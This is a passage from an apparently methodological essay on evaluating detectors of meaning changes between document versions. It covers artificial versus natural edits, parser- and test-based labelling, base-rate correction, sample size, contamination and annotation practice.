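Another task in SAGE labels changes by their intended effect. It treats shuffling all the sentences in a document as a change of meaning, and deleting every tenth character as superficial. These labels are mostly reasonable for a news story. But a specification made up of independent rules could mean the same thing after the shuffle, and a deleted character could turn the bank's 30 minutes into 3. Goel and colleagues apply these changes automatically to tens of thousands of documents, so exceptions like these keep the wrong label.

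### Testing detectors on real documents

A constructed test is useful only if it predicts how detectors will perform on real differences. Laban and colleagues' results already gave reason to doubt that it does. Their study compared accuracy (averaged over the two classes) on FactCC's planted errors with accuracy on AggreFact, which contains errors made by summarising software.

| Detector | Planted errors (FactCC) | Unplanned errors (AggreFact) |
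|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8% | 71.6% |
| QAFactEval | 93.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 73.6% |
| DAE | 67.2% | 76.0% |

DAE was the least accurate of the four on planted errors but the most accurate on unplanned ones. Someone who chose a detector by its FactCC score would have picked SummaC, which came last on AggreFact. The wrong labels in AggreFact probably lowered some scores but are unlikely to explain a 25-point fall.

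The strongest test of transfer compares two collections that both mark differences word by word. Vamvas and Sennrich built one of them, iSTS-RSD, from pairs of English headlines and image captions in which people had rated the similarity of matching phrases. They added PAWS paraphrases as examples with no differences and joined unrelated sentences into artificial five-sentence documents. In each pair, they shuffled the sentences of one document and machine-translated it. They assumed that the original labels still held in the new context and that findings from these documents would "roughly translate to natural documents".

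SwissGov-RSD, the collection of Swiss government pages, tests that assumption. It contains 224 documents in English, German, French and Italian, and Wastl and colleagues had annotators compare the English text with each of the others. The versions differ because of translation errors or because somebody updated one and not another. In one case, a paragraph about locating emergency callers appears in German but not in English. Annotators labelled each differing span from 1 (an unimportant detail differs) to 5 (the spans have nothing in common, or one text lacks the content).

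Two annotators labelled the same 25 documents in each language pair. The correlation between their word-by-word labels was 0.44 for French, 0.56 for German and 0.65 for Italian. They often noticed the same difference but marked it differently. One English–German annotator usually selected only the words that differed, while the other selected the whole phrase.

The table shows each detector's correlation with the human labels, multiplied by 100. Each step in iSTS-RSD adds to the one before. The last two columns are averages over German, French and Italian.

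| Detector | Single sentences | Paraphrases added | Five-sentence documents | Sentences shuffled | One side translated | Swiss documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 92.2 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 79.9 | 3.4 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on English–Italian | 82.6 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 8.2 |
| XLM-R with SimCSE, not fine-tuned for the task | 64.4 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 45.0 | 17.5 |
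| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 61.1 | 64.9 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 42.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with examples | 60.6 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 28.5 | 1.5 |

Every detector did far worse on the real Swiss documents than on the artificial ones. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was the best on the translated artificial documents, but its score fell by 78 points for German and 79 for French. XLM-R with SimCSE, an encoder that compares words by embedding similarity, was moderately accurate on the artificial documents but the best of these five on the real ones.

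Wastl and colleagues presented these results at a conference in July 2026, but the language models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, but only on the artificial documents. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do on the Swiss documents.

### What could explain the gap

The Swiss documents differ from the artificial ones in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause. The intermediate steps in iSTS-RSD and the agreement figures still give a rough idea of how much each difference could matter.

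Length is one possible cause of the scores near zero, since the Swiss texts average about 390 to 440 words and the translated artificial ones about 155 to 175. Joining sentences into five-sentence documents lowered the scores of the detectors in the table by only 3 to 7 points. Accuracy also fell slightly towards the end of the Swiss documents, and Llama often failed to finish its answer for texts of more than 1,200 words. Length therefore probably contributes, but the decline seems too gradual to explain scores that low.

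Working across languages is clearly difficult, since translating one side lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points and Llama's by 27. But the last two columns of the table cover the same three language pairs, so the iSTS-RSD scores already include most of this drop. The kind of translation may still matter. Machine translation usually follows the original sentence closely, while officials may rephrase, combine or expand sentences, and a detector has to recognise which of those changes are harmless.

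The labels are also more skewed in the Swiss documents, where 10–17% of the words are part of a difference, compared with 25–30% in iSTS-RSD. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the words that differ and 10% of those that don't. With simple yes/no labels, its correlation would be 0.69 if 27% of the words differed and 0.60 if 13% did. Even if a detector's behaviour didn't change, skew could lower its score by several points, but not by 70.

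Noisier annotation could account for more of the fall. If a detector matched one annotator as well as the other annotator did, it would score about 55 on average. At that score, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini would have fallen by 25 points, but it fell by 76. This comparison is rough because the agreement figures come from only 25 documents per language pair. Still, inconsistency between annotators probably can't explain most of the fall, because the two annotators agreed with each other much more than any detector agreed with their labels.

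Another explanation for the fine-tuned detectors is that they learned how the artificial documents were made. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 15 on the translated documents before fine-tuning and 80 after training on examples built the same way. Wastl and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to patterns in those examples. They didn't run the original GPT-4o-mini on the Swiss documents, so nobody knows whether fine-tuning made it worse there.

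Fine-tuning can't explain the drop for GPT-4o, which received only a prompt with three examples. All three were pairs of short headlines, so they showed little of what the Swiss annotators would mark. The required format of one label per word may also have hurt performance. GPT-4o returned the wrong number of labels for 2.1% of the Swiss texts, and Llama for 7.0%. Wastl and colleagues padded or cut these answers to fit, which can put labels on the wrong words, but there were too few of them to account for the whole drop.

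A better experiment would insert constructed edits into the Swiss documents and have the same annotators label them alongside the natural differences, so that document length and languages were also the same for both. If a detector found the constructed edits but missed the natural ones, the likely cause would be how the edits arose. If it missed both, the more likely cause would be the documents or the detector.

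## Letting parsers and tests decide whether meaning changed

Human annotators are slow and don't always agree, so some researchers have a program decide whether two texts differ in meaning. This works best for documents with a formal structure, such as recipes, accounting ledgers and computer code. The program applies the same rules to every pair, but somebody has to write those rules, which determine what can count as a change.

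### Comparing parsed documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research released in April 2026. It tests how well language models preserve documents while editing them, and covers 52 kinds of document, from crystallography files to sheet music. In each task, a model follows an instruction and then its reverse. For example, it splits a ledger into one file per expense category and then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in meaning is an error. The models make these errors unprompted, so the errors are more like natural edits than constructed ones.

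Each kind of document has its own structured parser and a function that scores the match between two versions from 0 to 1. For a recipe, the parser extracts the ingredients (with names, quantities and units), the steps and the tips, and the function combines their similarities:

score = 0.4 × ingredient similarity + 0.4 × step similarity + 0.2 × tip similarity

Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, because the amounts are equal once converted. Neither does shuffling the ingredient list. Changing 200 g to 800 g replaces only one character, but Laban and colleagues report that it can severely lower the score.

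How far the score falls depends on how the function scores the ingredient list. If ten ingredients counted equally, one wrong quantity would lower the score by at most 0.04, even though four times the butter would ruin most cakes. With 25 ingredients the drop would be at most 0.016, and the recipe would still score above 0.98, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Anyone who turns these scores into binary labels should therefore be wary of setting the cut-off much below 1.

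The weights also reflect a judgment about what matters. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* explains that the score measures damage to a document's content, not whether the model completed its task or satisfied the user. A recipe that has lost all its tips scores 0.80, even though an experienced cook might not miss them. The parser is therefore closer to a truth-conditional rule than to one based on a reader's decision.

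### Checking the parser

Laban and colleagues tested each parser by ablation, deleting part of the input to see how the score changed. If they removed K of a document's N blocks, the score had to be no higher than 1 − K/N. For example, removing 5 of 20 blocks had to lower the score to 0.75 or less.

This check catches a parser that skips part of the document, and it also constrains the weights. Suppose a recipe has five ingredients, five steps and ten tips, and each item counts equally within its group. Deleting five tips removes a quarter of the blocks but lowers the score only to 0.90, so the recipe weights would fail the check here.

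However, the ablation rule tests only deletions. A parser that counted the ingredients but ignored their quantities could pass it and still miss the change to 800 g. This gap is serious because the strongest models that Laban and colleagues tested did most of their damage without deleting anything. Across 38 kinds of document, missing content accounted for an estimated 70–73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of that done by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rest was content that was present but wrong.

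Laban and colleagues also investigated low scores and fixed any parser that had rejected a correct document because of its formatting. This reduces false alarms but is unlikely to find damaged documents that wrongly received high scores. They acknowledge that errors go undetected if the parser doesn't capture the relevant part of the meaning, and they don't report comparing the scores with human labels. A fuller check could use constructed edits to test whether scores fall when quantities are altered but not when the text is harmlessly reworded.

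### Scoring other detectors against the parser

Laban and colleagues also used the parsers' scores as reference labels to test general-purpose detectors. On 9,851 pairs of documents, sampled across all 52 kinds and the full range of scores, they calculated the Spearman (rank) correlation between each detector's scores and the parser's. The best detector was GPT-5.4, which rated each pair from 0 to 100 and reached a correlation of 0.634.

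Some of these pairs were easy because a model had returned an empty or truncated file, which any detector can spot from its length. On the about 4,600 pairs whose documents differed in length by no more than 20%, GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.474. Edit distance, a measure of shared word sequences, and a small embedding model all scored about 0.40. BERTScore, which matches individual words by their embeddings, scored 0.284, but it reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents that typically have 2,000 to 5,000.

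Edit distance and the word-sequence measure penalised documents for harmless rewording, while embedding models and language-model judges gave high scores to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors.

Laban and colleagues say that the general-purpose detectors capture at most 25% of the variance in the parsers' scores. This is true for pairs of similar length, where a correlation of 0.474 means that 22% of the variance is captured. Over all pairs, GPT-5.4 captures 40%.

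Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how detectors weight changes rather than whether they detect them. Suppose one version of a ten-ingredient recipe changes the butter to 800 g and another omits all the tips. If ingredients count equally, the parser scores the first at 0.96 or higher and the second at 0.80. A judge that detects both changes but rates the butter change as worse would rank the versions in the opposite order, which would lower its correlation with the parser. These correlations therefore depend on both whether a judge detects a change and whether it weights the change as the parser does.

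### Running both versions of a program

For code, a test can run both versions on the same input. If the results differ, the edit has changed the program's behaviour. This resembles the two-way conformance rule, except that running the code reveals the consequences an annotator would otherwise have to imagine.

Programmers often refactor code, which means restructuring it with the aim of keeping its behaviour the same. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether a commit (a saved set of changes) achieves this. One commit in an Apache project replaced three lines of list-copying code with one shorter line. The new line returns a list that programs can't add to or remove from, so code that used to work can now crash, even though the change looks like tidying up.

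Existing tests often can't run on both versions of the code. If a commit renames a function, a test that calls it by the old name fails even though the behaviour is the same. So SemaDiff looks for unchanged code that uses the changed part, and has a language model write more such code. The model then writes tests for this code, and SemaDiff runs them on both versions. It classifies the commit as meaning-preserving only if every test gives the same result on both.

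Ayub and colleagues still needed human labels to check whether the tool was right. They collected 183 commits from seven open-source Java projects, and three of the researchers independently gave each commit a label, a short description and a confidence score. They then met to discuss 41 ambiguous commits and agree on their labels. Some were so hard to judge that the researchers wrote tests themselves.

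Fifteen of the debated commits added a function without affecting what the program already did, such as by making a private method available to other programs. The researchers labeled every such addition as meaning-changing because somebody might misuse the new access. A different rule would have put some of these commits in the meaning-preserving class. The final set has 88 meaning-preserving commits and 95 meaning-changing ones.

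The table compares SemaDiff, which here uses GPT-5 to write the code and tests, with asking GPT-5 directly whether a commit preserves meaning. Most of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Changing commits found (of 95) | Preserving commits wrongly flagged (of 88) | No result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemaDiff | 53 | 0 | 7 | 76% |
| GPT-5 asked directly | 87 | 16 | 0 | 87% |

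Asking the model directly gave higher accuracy and found many more of the changes, but 16 of its 103 alarms were false. SemaDiff raised no false alarms, and a programmer can check each commit it flags by rerunning the test that revealed the difference. However, 37 (30%) of the 123 commits it labelled meaning-preserving had changed the program's behaviour. SemaDiff could therefore supply material edits with little checking, but the edits it labels cosmetic would need review. The material edits would also be a biased sample, because SemaDiff finds the changes that are easiest to reveal with a test.

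### Why passing tests doesn't prove equivalence

A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six language models refactor Python programs, then ran the original and refactored versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. This method, called differential fuzzing, found 933 refactorings that had changed a program's behaviour. Of these, 202 (21.65%) had passed every test that came with the original program.

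More tests don't necessarily catch more changed programs. One of the study's three collections had about 21 tests per problem and another had 3, but their tests missed almost the same share of changed programs (22.4% and 21.6%). Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests exercise the same parts of the code. Fuzzing tries only some of the possible inputs, so the true number of changed programs may be higher.

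A stronger method searches for an input on which the two versions give different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to systems that translate questions into SQL database queries. The usual test runs a system's query and a human-written reference query on one database, and accepts the system's query if the results match. SpotIt instead uses a logical solver to look for a small database on which the results differ. Under this test, the reported accuracy of ten systems fell by 11.3–14.2%, and their ranking changed. The search covers only databases below a chosen size, because no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of queries.

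When the queries differed, the human-written reference was often the wrong one. One question asked for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level. Both queries returned the same date on the test database, but the reference query had a condition that didn't properly exclude normal results. Another question asked how many male patients matched a description. One query counted patients and the other counted their examinations, and Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The solver can prove that two queries differ, but somebody still has to decide which one matches the question's intended meaning.

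### Errors in the labelling program

A faulty program repeats its mistake wherever the same pattern occurs, while a person who misreads one edit may read the next one correctly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that read a language-model judge's verdicts on trivia answers. The program searched for the word CORRECT first, and since INCORRECT contains it, every wrong answer was recorded as right, for a total of 190 correct and none incorrect. The researchers noticed because a model that small could not have answered every question correctly, and they had already read some of its wrong answers. Checking label counts for impossible values takes a few minutes and would catch many faults of this kind, though not a parser that misses only a few changes.

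Some questions about legal texts need only a lookup. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a program that flags a cited clause if an official record marks it as replaced. The program can't flag the clause if the record doesn't link it to its replacement. A flag also shows only that a newer text exists, and that text may mean the same thing as the old one.

### What a rule for prose could borrow

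Most specifications are written in ordinary prose, which has no ready-made parser. DELEGATE-52 favours structured documents for this reason, and its one domain of open-ended writing, fiction, needed a specialised method of evaluation. Annotators can still borrow the idea by filling in a short form for each version of a clause, which a program then compares. For the bank's original clause, the form might read:

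- Party: the assistant
- Duty: must not disclose an account balance
- Condition: none (the ban applies to every call)
- Exception: identity verified within the last 30 minutes

If the program converts units, the half-hour edit produces the same form as the original. The sixty-minute edit changes the exception, and the "should" edit changes the duty. For the "share" edit, somebody has to decide whether the program should treat "share" and "disclose" as equivalent, and that decision applies to every clause.

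The change to passive voice doesn't show up in this form, because the form doesn't record who does the verifying. Adding a field for that person would reveal the change, but no form has a field for everything. Filling in the fields also takes judgment. Rhodes and Singer's restated rules sometimes lost a qualifying clause, and an annotator or a model could leave out an exception just as easily.

Annotators can also borrow the idea of a test by writing a list of imagined calls and deciding, for each version of the clause, whether the assistant may disclose or confirm the balance. The answers below assume Ben's narrower reading of "share".

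| Call | Original | Sixty-minute | "Should" | "Share" | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caller gave a passcode 45 minutes ago | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The caller is unverified, but there is a good reason to depart from the rule | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| An unverified caller guesses the balance and asks whether it is right | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The phone system recognised the caller's voice 10 minutes ago, without a passcode | No | No | No | No | Yes |

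Each of these edits changes the answer for exactly one call, and the half-hour edit changes none. Under the two-way conformance rule, one changed answer makes an edit material. Matching answers are weaker evidence that an edit is cosmetic, as they are for code, because the list may be missing a call whose answer would change. Annotators should keep the list of calls with the labels so that they can run any new call against the edits already labelled cosmetic.

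## Sampling the test set: base rates, size and likeness to use

A builder may have thousands of natural and constructed edits but only enough money to label a few hundred. Even if every label is right, the choice of which edits to label affects how well a detector scores.

### Correcting for the base rate

If 5% of the edits to a specification are material, annotators must label about 4,000 random edits to find 200 material ones. Builders therefore oversample material edits, often to half of the set.

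Oversampling doesn't change a detector's recall or its false-positive rate (the share of cosmetic edits it flags), provided the builder picks edits at random within each class. It does raise precision, because fewer cosmetic edits are left to set off false alarms. With *b* as the base rate:

precision = recall × *b* / (recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

The table applies this formula to a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

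| Base rate | True alarms per 1,000 edits | False alarms per 1,000 edits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector's accuracy is 90% in every row, but at a base rate of 5% about two out of three alarms are false. For 90% precision at that base rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

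Researchers can estimate a detector's precision in real use by weighting the edits in a balanced test set. Each edit's weight is its class's share of edits in real use divided by that class's share of the set. Suppose the set has 100 material and 100 cosmetic edits, and the detector raises 90 true alarms and 10 false ones. If 5% of edits in real use are material, each material edit has a weight of 0.1 (0.05/0.5) and each cosmetic edit has a weight of 1.9 (0.95/0.5). The true alarms then count as 9 and the false ones as 19, which gives a precision of 9/28, or 32%.

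The base rate in use should come from a random sample of edits to the kind of document the detector will check. If 15 edits out of 300 are material, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The detector's precision could then be between 22% and 44%.

A published share of material edits is a poor substitute for a measured base rate, because the dataset's builders may have filtered the edits. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) started with about 200 million Wikipedia revisions for *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They kept the 305,000 edited sentences that a BERT classifier scored as most likely to contain a factual change, and annotators found such a change in 35% of them. The share among all Wikipedia edits is presumably lower.

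Builders who use weak labels to find material edits have to weight recall as well. In the earlier audit example, a sample of 100 edits with each label should contain about 75 material ones, 5 of them labelled cosmetic. If a detector catches 2 of those 5 and 66 of the other 70, its raw recall is 91% (68/75). But the sample includes only a ninth of the edits labelled cosmetic, so each of those counts nine times, and recall on the full collection is about 73% (84/115). This estimate is less biased but depends heavily on five edits.

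### How many edits, and from how many documents

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a detector catches 45 of 50 material edits, its measured recall is 90%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 98%. Its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%.

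The formula is also unreliable for small sets, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for fewer than a few hundred items. If the detector had caught all 50 edits, the formula would give a standard error of zero, implying that the detector's recall was certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 79% to 96% for 45 out of 50 and 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

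Halving the standard error takes four times as many material edits. The set also needs many cosmetic edits, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 of them could still have a false-positive rate of 3%. At that rate, with 90% recall and a base rate of 5%, its precision would be only 61%.

Miller recommends comparing two detectors edit by edit. Suppose that on 200 material edits one detector misses 20 and the other 32, a gap of 6 points in recall. If researchers treat the two results as unrelated, the gap has a standard error of 3.4 points and could easily be due to chance. But if both detectors missed the same 16 edits, comparing them edit by edit reduces the standard error to 2.2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

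All of these calculations assume that edits are independent, which edits from one document usually aren't. An editor who changes "must" to "should" in 20 places produces 20 edits that a detector will probably either all catch or all miss. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of edits per document and ρ is the correlation between a detector's results on edits from the same document. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If the 50 material edits come from 10 documents and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the standard error rises from 4.2 to 6.3 points, about what 23 independent edits would give.

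The correction can be much larger. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. According to *GYROval*, even corrected standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. Sampling a few edits from each of many documents is therefore more useful than sampling many edits from a few. The software library *evalci* (2026) can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups instead of single items.

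Researchers should also keep documents whole when they divide a set into one part for training or tuning a detector and another for testing it. Otherwise, a detector could learn that edits to "Net Revenue" in a particular contract are usually material, and then be tested on the same contract. Schuster and colleagues assigned whole Wikipedia articles to the training, development or test data. Successive versions of one document belong together for the same reason, as do all the edits constructed from one source text. Privacy policies that share a template probably do too, even if they come from different companies.

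### When detectors choose the edits

Annotators find more material edits per hour if a detector picks out likely ones for them, but the resulting test set overstates that detector's recall. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 80 of 100 material edits, and their misses are unrelated. If annotators check only the edits that A flags, the only material edits in the set will be the 80 that A caught. A's measured recall is then 100%, while B's is still about 80%, because B caught about 64 of those 80. If the builder instead keeps only the material edits that A missed, A's measured recall is zero and B's is still about 80%.

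The BERT classifier that chose edits for Schuster and colleagues' VitaminC dataset may have had a milder effect of this kind. Material edits that it scored low never reached the annotators, so detectors that miss the same kinds of edits lose no points for it. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), about 47% of the real revisions in VitaminC change a number. Numbers in Wikipedia go out of date quickly, but the classifier may also have recognised such changes more easily.

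Some builders keep only the items on which detectors disagree, since annotators add little where the answer is obvious. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five detectors on summaries written by ten language models and kept the source passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. On the final set, the 12 detectors they tested had accuracies of 45% to 58%, averaged over the two classes.

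Much of that poor performance follows from the selection. If two detectors give opposite yes/no answers on every item, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies must average 50%, however good both are on ordinary items. With five detectors, the average need not be exactly 50%, but the five that Bao and colleagues used for selection averaged 51.5%, and the other seven averaged 53.7%. Selecting for disagreement also removes most of the items that every detector gets wrong, and those are the items a user would most want to know about. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for all samples.

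*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how scores change when one model is used to filter the test set. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations and removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right. They did this with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on the examples that remained each time. On an entailment test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models was used as the filter.

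The ranking of the models changed with the filter. Apart from the weakest, which could not drop any lower, models typically dropped several places on the set they had filtered themselves, and none rose. Stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. A test of edits built with a stronger filter would therefore contain more cases like "share" and the passive edit, and probably more wrong labels.

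*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on test sets built from a system's failures "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". A difficult subset can still show which kinds of edit a detector gets wrong, if researchers report its results separately from those for a random sample. If researchers need a detector to help find edits, it shouldn't be one of those under test, and annotators should also label a random sample of the edits it didn't flag.

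### Edits that a model has already seen

Language models train on public text, so a language-model judge's training data may include edits from the test set. The two versions alone wouldn't show whether a change was material, but a discussion of the edit might. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open collection of training text, includes only the latest version of each Wikipedia page, but it also includes the talk pages where editors discuss changes. A test set published with its labels leaks the answers more directly.

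The clearest recent evidence of contamination comes from a study of code, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public software projects. The researchers gave models a task's identifier and fragments of the bug report but no code, and experts looked for details that the model could not have got from the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

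Contamination can change a ranking if it affects some models more than others. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build programs from specifications and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original public code. Three models exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, while eight others never did.

A model with access to tools can also look up the answer during the test. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that the test environments of another coding benchmark contained the project's later history, including the fixes. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3, but barely affected some other models. Similarly, a judge that can search the web could find an edit's summary on Wikipedia.

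These figures probably overstate the risk for divergence detectors, because a model that recalls a bug fix has most of the answer, but a detector that recalls an edit must still classify it as material or cosmetic.

The simplest remedy is to use revisions made after a model's training cutoff, which are easy to get. *WPTokens* (2026), for example, uses a copy of French Wikipedia from April 2026 with the full text of every revision. The builder should still remove reverts, because a recent revert may restore a sentence written years before the cutoff. *WPTokens* finds them by checking whether a revision is identical to one of the previous 15. Even in an ordinary new edit, the "before" text may predate the cutoff, so a cautious builder would choose documents that didn't exist before then.

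The training data of later models may include revisions that were new when the test set was built, so each edit needs a date. To compare several models, researchers can use only the edits made after the latest of the models' training cutoffs.

Comparing scores on edits from before and after a model's training cutoff is a weak check for contamination, partly because the official cutoff may not match the date of the text the model learned most from. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how well models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 but predicted the 2019 versions best, because their other web data contained many older copies of the articles. An edit from 2021 could therefore predate a model's official cutoff and still be poorly represented in its training data.

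The result also depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed this with papers in mathematics and physics. When a language model wrote the questions, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on papers from after their cutoffs. When models instead filled in blanks in the papers' abstracts, the three tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers. The absence of a drop therefore doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated.

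Rewriting a test can make it less recognisable to models that have seen it before. Chen and colleagues renamed, reordered and rewrote code without changing what it did, and the models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so the fall probably happened because the code was less familiar, not because the tasks were harder. Someone building a test set could similarly rename the parties and products in both versions of a document. Letting a language model paraphrase the text freely is riskier, because it may change the difference that the label describes.

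### From revisions to model outputs

Even a large, random and uncontaminated set of revisions doesn't show how well a detector checks a model's output against a specification. Most sentences in a revised document have a counterpart in the old version, but an output may have no counterpart in the specification.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's tests of its Model Spec. The clause requires a model to follow all applicable instructions unless they conflict with a higher authority. An app's developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. The compliant output is one haiku. A detector that aligned the sentences of the clause and the output would find that the whole clause had been replaced by a poem.

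Whether an output complies also depends on the situation, as it does for the bank's clause:

| Situation | Assistant's reply | Complies? |
|---|---|---|
| The caller verified 10 minutes ago and asks for the balance | "Your balance is £240." | Yes |
| The caller verified 45 minutes ago and asks for the balance | "Your balance is £240." | No |
| An unverified caller guesses £240 | "Yes, that's right." | No |
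| An unverified caller asks for the balance | "Please enter your passcode first." | Yes |
| An unverified caller asks when the branch opens | "At nine." | Yes |

The first two replies are identical but have opposite labels, so a detector that is given only the clause and the reply must get one wrong. Each test item therefore needs the clause, the situation and the reply. The fourth reply adds a passcode that the clause doesn't mention, and the fifth ignores the clause because the clause doesn't apply. Both would look like material changes in a revision of the specification.

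A builder needs labelled examples of each of these relations before claiming that results on revisions hold for outputs. The examples should include pairs of situations that differ in one decisive fact, harmless and harmful added details, and replies that apply a general rule to a particular case. They should also include replies that rightly ignore a clause and replies that omit something a clause requires, such as a warning.

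Guo and Wolfe's dataset has 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec, each with a short description of what counts as compliance. To check the descriptions, they wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them compliant or noncompliant, and tested whether the descriptions led to the same labels. Such responses could serve as test items, but a test set also needs outputs from real use, for the same reason that it needs natural edits as well as constructed ones.

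The base rate then depends on the model under test. An automated grader judged 72% of GPT-4o's responses compliant and 89% of GPT-5 Thinking's. If those verdicts were right, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of 78% on GPT-4o's violations and only 53% on GPT-5 Thinking's. Guo and Wolfe caution that their prompts don't reflect how often each situation arises in use, so neither precision figure would apply to a deployed system.

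Builders should also record which version of the specification they used for each label. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that OpenAI updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and that outsiders don't know which version a model was trained on. An output that follows last year's rule may therefore violate this year's. It still counts as a violation of the current text, but anyone trying to explain it would first need to compare the two versions of the rule.

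## Collecting human judgments and measuring how far they agree

Once a builder has a written rule and a sample of edits, annotators apply the rule to the edits. How the builder organises their work affects the labels and determines how much anyone can learn when two annotators disagree.

### Running an annotation round

Annotators usually start with training items, which are edits with known labels and explanations. According to *Making Revisions Understandable*, studies commonly combine detailed guidelines with examples, live demonstrations and practice rounds with feedback. Du and colleagues also used strict qualification tests to choose the crowd workers who labelled IteraTeR. Training items should stay out of the test set and any agreement figure because annotators have already seen the answers.

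Each annotator then works alone. If Ben can see Anna's labels, he may follow her when he is unsure, and their agreement will look better than it is. Annotators can discuss the hard edits after the builder has calculated agreement.

Having several people judge every edit is expensive, so some projects measure agreement on a small shared set and divide up the rest. For *Re3*, two annotators linked reviewers' requests to the resulting revisions in eight documents, reaching an alpha of 0.68, and each later document had only one annotator. That figure wouldn't reflect any drift in an annotator's standard after the first eight documents. Spreading the shared edits through the whole round would help detect it.

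Annotators should not know which version is newer, since many people will assume that a revision corrects the text. Under a truth-conditional or two-way conformance rule, the order of the versions doesn't affect the label, so the builder can shuffle them. Hiding where an edit came from also helps. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had people check rewritten scientific claims without telling them which instruction had produced each rewrite. An annotator who knew that a language model had been asked for a cautious tone would probably look harder for weakened claims.

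Wu and colleagues highlighted the changed words so that everybody judged the same change. *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022) suggests how much this matters. Several editors independently revised 64 academic documents, and their agreement on where to edit was only about 0.3. When they edited the same or overlapping passages, their labels agreed at a rate of about 0.8. Editors improving a paper have more room to differ than annotators comparing two fixed texts, but the annotators of the Swiss government pages also marked the same difference in different ways. The drawback of highlighting is that it does not show whether a reader would have noticed the change unaided.

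The builder tests each person's consistency by repeating some edits late in the round. Suppose Anna and Ben each give 95% of their repeated edits the same label both times, but agree with each other on only 75%. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, they would agree with each other about as often as with themselves, so most of their disagreement must have a stable cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly uses a second round of judgments to estimate stable differences between annotators separately from the difficulty of each item.

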